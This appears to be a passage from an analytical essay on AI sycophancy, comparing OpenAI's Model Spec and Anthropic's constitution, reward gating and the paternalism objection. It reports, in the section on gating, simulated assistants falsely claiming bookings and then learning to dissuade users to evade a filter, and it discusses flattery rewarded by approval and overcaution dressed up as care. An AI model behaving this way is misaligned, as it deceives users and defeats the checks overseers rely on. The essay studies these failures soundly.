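A developer can also write a standard for how its assistant should treat people, then judge replies against it. The standard can require the assistant to admit that a booking failed, even if the user would never have known. It can also protect people outside the conversation, who cannot rate the replies.

OpenAI's standard is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company published a new version on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom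 America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attention to everyone the model's actions affect, which would cover the sister in the family quarrel.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a passage from the new text in which OpenAI says that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they did not anticipate. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For example, it can mention that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its own prediction as a decision the user has already made.

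In an earlier edition, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed preventing serious harm to users among its goals and already asked its models to support people's ties with others and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional dependence.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company hopes Claude will have. It asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and not to flatter them or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills might. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

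Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as rules for action and Anthropic's as emphasizing character and virtue. But the two are similar on users' long-term interests: both companies want their assistants to consider what users would want on reflection, and both warn against deciding for them.

### Whether a written standard can outrank approval

A standard affects an assistant only if the developer uses it in training or in release decisions, and the way it enters the reward matters. In the earlier example of a frank and a flattering reply to a business plan, the rewards were a weighted sum, and flattery won once the weight on predicted thumbs-up exceeded 0.28. A developer could instead make the standard a gate and count predicted approval only for replies that pass it:

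R = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + w3 × predicted thumbs-up, if the reply meets the standard

R = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety, if it does not

If the flattering reply fails because it leaves out the plan's main risk, its reward stays at 0.69. The frank reply starts at 0.83 and approval can only raise that, so it scores higher than the flattering reply no matter how much weight approval is given. Approval would still help the assistant choose between two honest ways of giving the same warning.

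The gate can block only the bad replies that its judge recognizes. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming it had made bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. A judge that reads only the conversation also cannot know whether the carpenter will be fined, though it can check that the reply mentioned the possibility.

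Models do not always follow their developers' standards. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how they should behave. It used each developer's own models as judges, reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when that developer's models judge it. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. The judges may share the tested models' blind spots, so actual compliance could be worse. Newer models may do better.

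KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". KIberblick also reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style can depend more on users' preferences. This is reasonable for length or formality. But praise and a confident tone are partly matters of style too, so the change could give users' approval more influence over the features that make sycophancy attractive.

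Examples help show what a standard requires, but Mowshowitz finds the new Spec's examples weak. Many of the added ones have answers that several principles would already support, so they give little guidance for hard cases. Few people would object if an assistant asked whether they really wanted to send a furious email. The right response is less clear when someone has spent every evening for a year with an AI companion, says this makes them happy, and asks it to stop mentioning other people.

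### The objection from paternalism

If a developer trains an assistant to serve people's long-term interests, someone other than the user decides what those interests are. This is paternalism, interference with people's choices for their own good. The objection applies to the statistical remedies as well as the written standards, because someone other than the user also chooses which outcomes to include in a simulator's outputs, which anchor defines value, and what counts as being well in a wellbeing survey.

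There are good reasons to distrust a developer's judgment of what is good for users. The developer knows very little about a user's life. A runner, for example, may care more about one race than about her knee at sixty because she is running it for a friend who died. The developer's mistakes could also affect everyone who uses the assistant. Its interests differ from the user's as well. A company afraid of lawsuits may call excessive caution "care", and a company that sells subscriptions may decide that frequent use is good for people. The workers who wrote briefs with planning prompts had a legitimate complaint about losing 11 minutes, and a company that dismissed their low ratings as short-sighted would have ignored it.

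Developers who train on ratings still make judgements about what is good for users. At Meta, researchers chose to count hearts, decided how much weight to give them, and treated no feedback as a 0. Users had no say in these choices. A developer that optimises for clicks also takes a view of what is good for users, but doesn't have to defend it.

Many of the mistakes the remedies correct are also factual. A customer who needs 8K resolution does not want a television without it, so an assistant that tells the truth about the resolution serves the customer's own aim. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in *On Liberty*, his classic case against paternalism. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, Mill thought the passer-by should only warn him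 and let him choose.

OpenAI's position is close to Mill's. The model should point out the danger and leave the decision to the user, and users can explicitly override many of its default behaviours. The runner would get a clear warning that training on a sore knee could ruin her race, then the plan if she still wanted it. She might rate a reply with that warning lower, and the developer would have to accept this.

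Users can also set the standard themselves. Someone learning Spanish could ask an assistant to correct every mistake for the next three months, and the developer could judge replies by whether they served that goal. A thumbs-down from an irritated learner would count for less, because the learner had already decided what mattered more. This suits people whose impulses conflict with their considered preferences, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

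But people set goals on impulse too, and their circumstances change. The assistant therefore needs a rule for when a new wish replaces an old goal, perhaps after a day's delay. Many users will never set a goal, so the developer still has to choose a default.

With hindsight ratings, the user still judges the advice, but does so later. This answers the objection well if the user has simply learned how things turned out. It works less well if the advice has changed what the user values, because someone who was talked into cutting off their family may later approve of the decision. Simulated hindsight is weaker than real hindsight because a model predicts the judgement the user would have made.

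Publishing the standard makes the developer's power easier to challenge. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why an AI treats them as it does, so that they can identify and question unfair treatment. Outsiders can criticise a sentence in a public document much more easily than a number inside a reward model. They still need evidence of how the assistant behaves, and they can criticise the rules without having any right to change them.

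None of these replies fully covers people whose judgement is impaired at the time. A frightened user convinced that the neighbours are spying on them may set out to prove it, reject every warning, and still approve of the assistant's help weeks later. Someone then has to decide, against the user's expressed wishes, that the assistant should not confirm the belief. Declining to confirm it interferes only mildly, since the user remains free to believe it and to seek help elsewhere. Honesty would also require an assistant to decline even if it had no view about the user's wellbeing.
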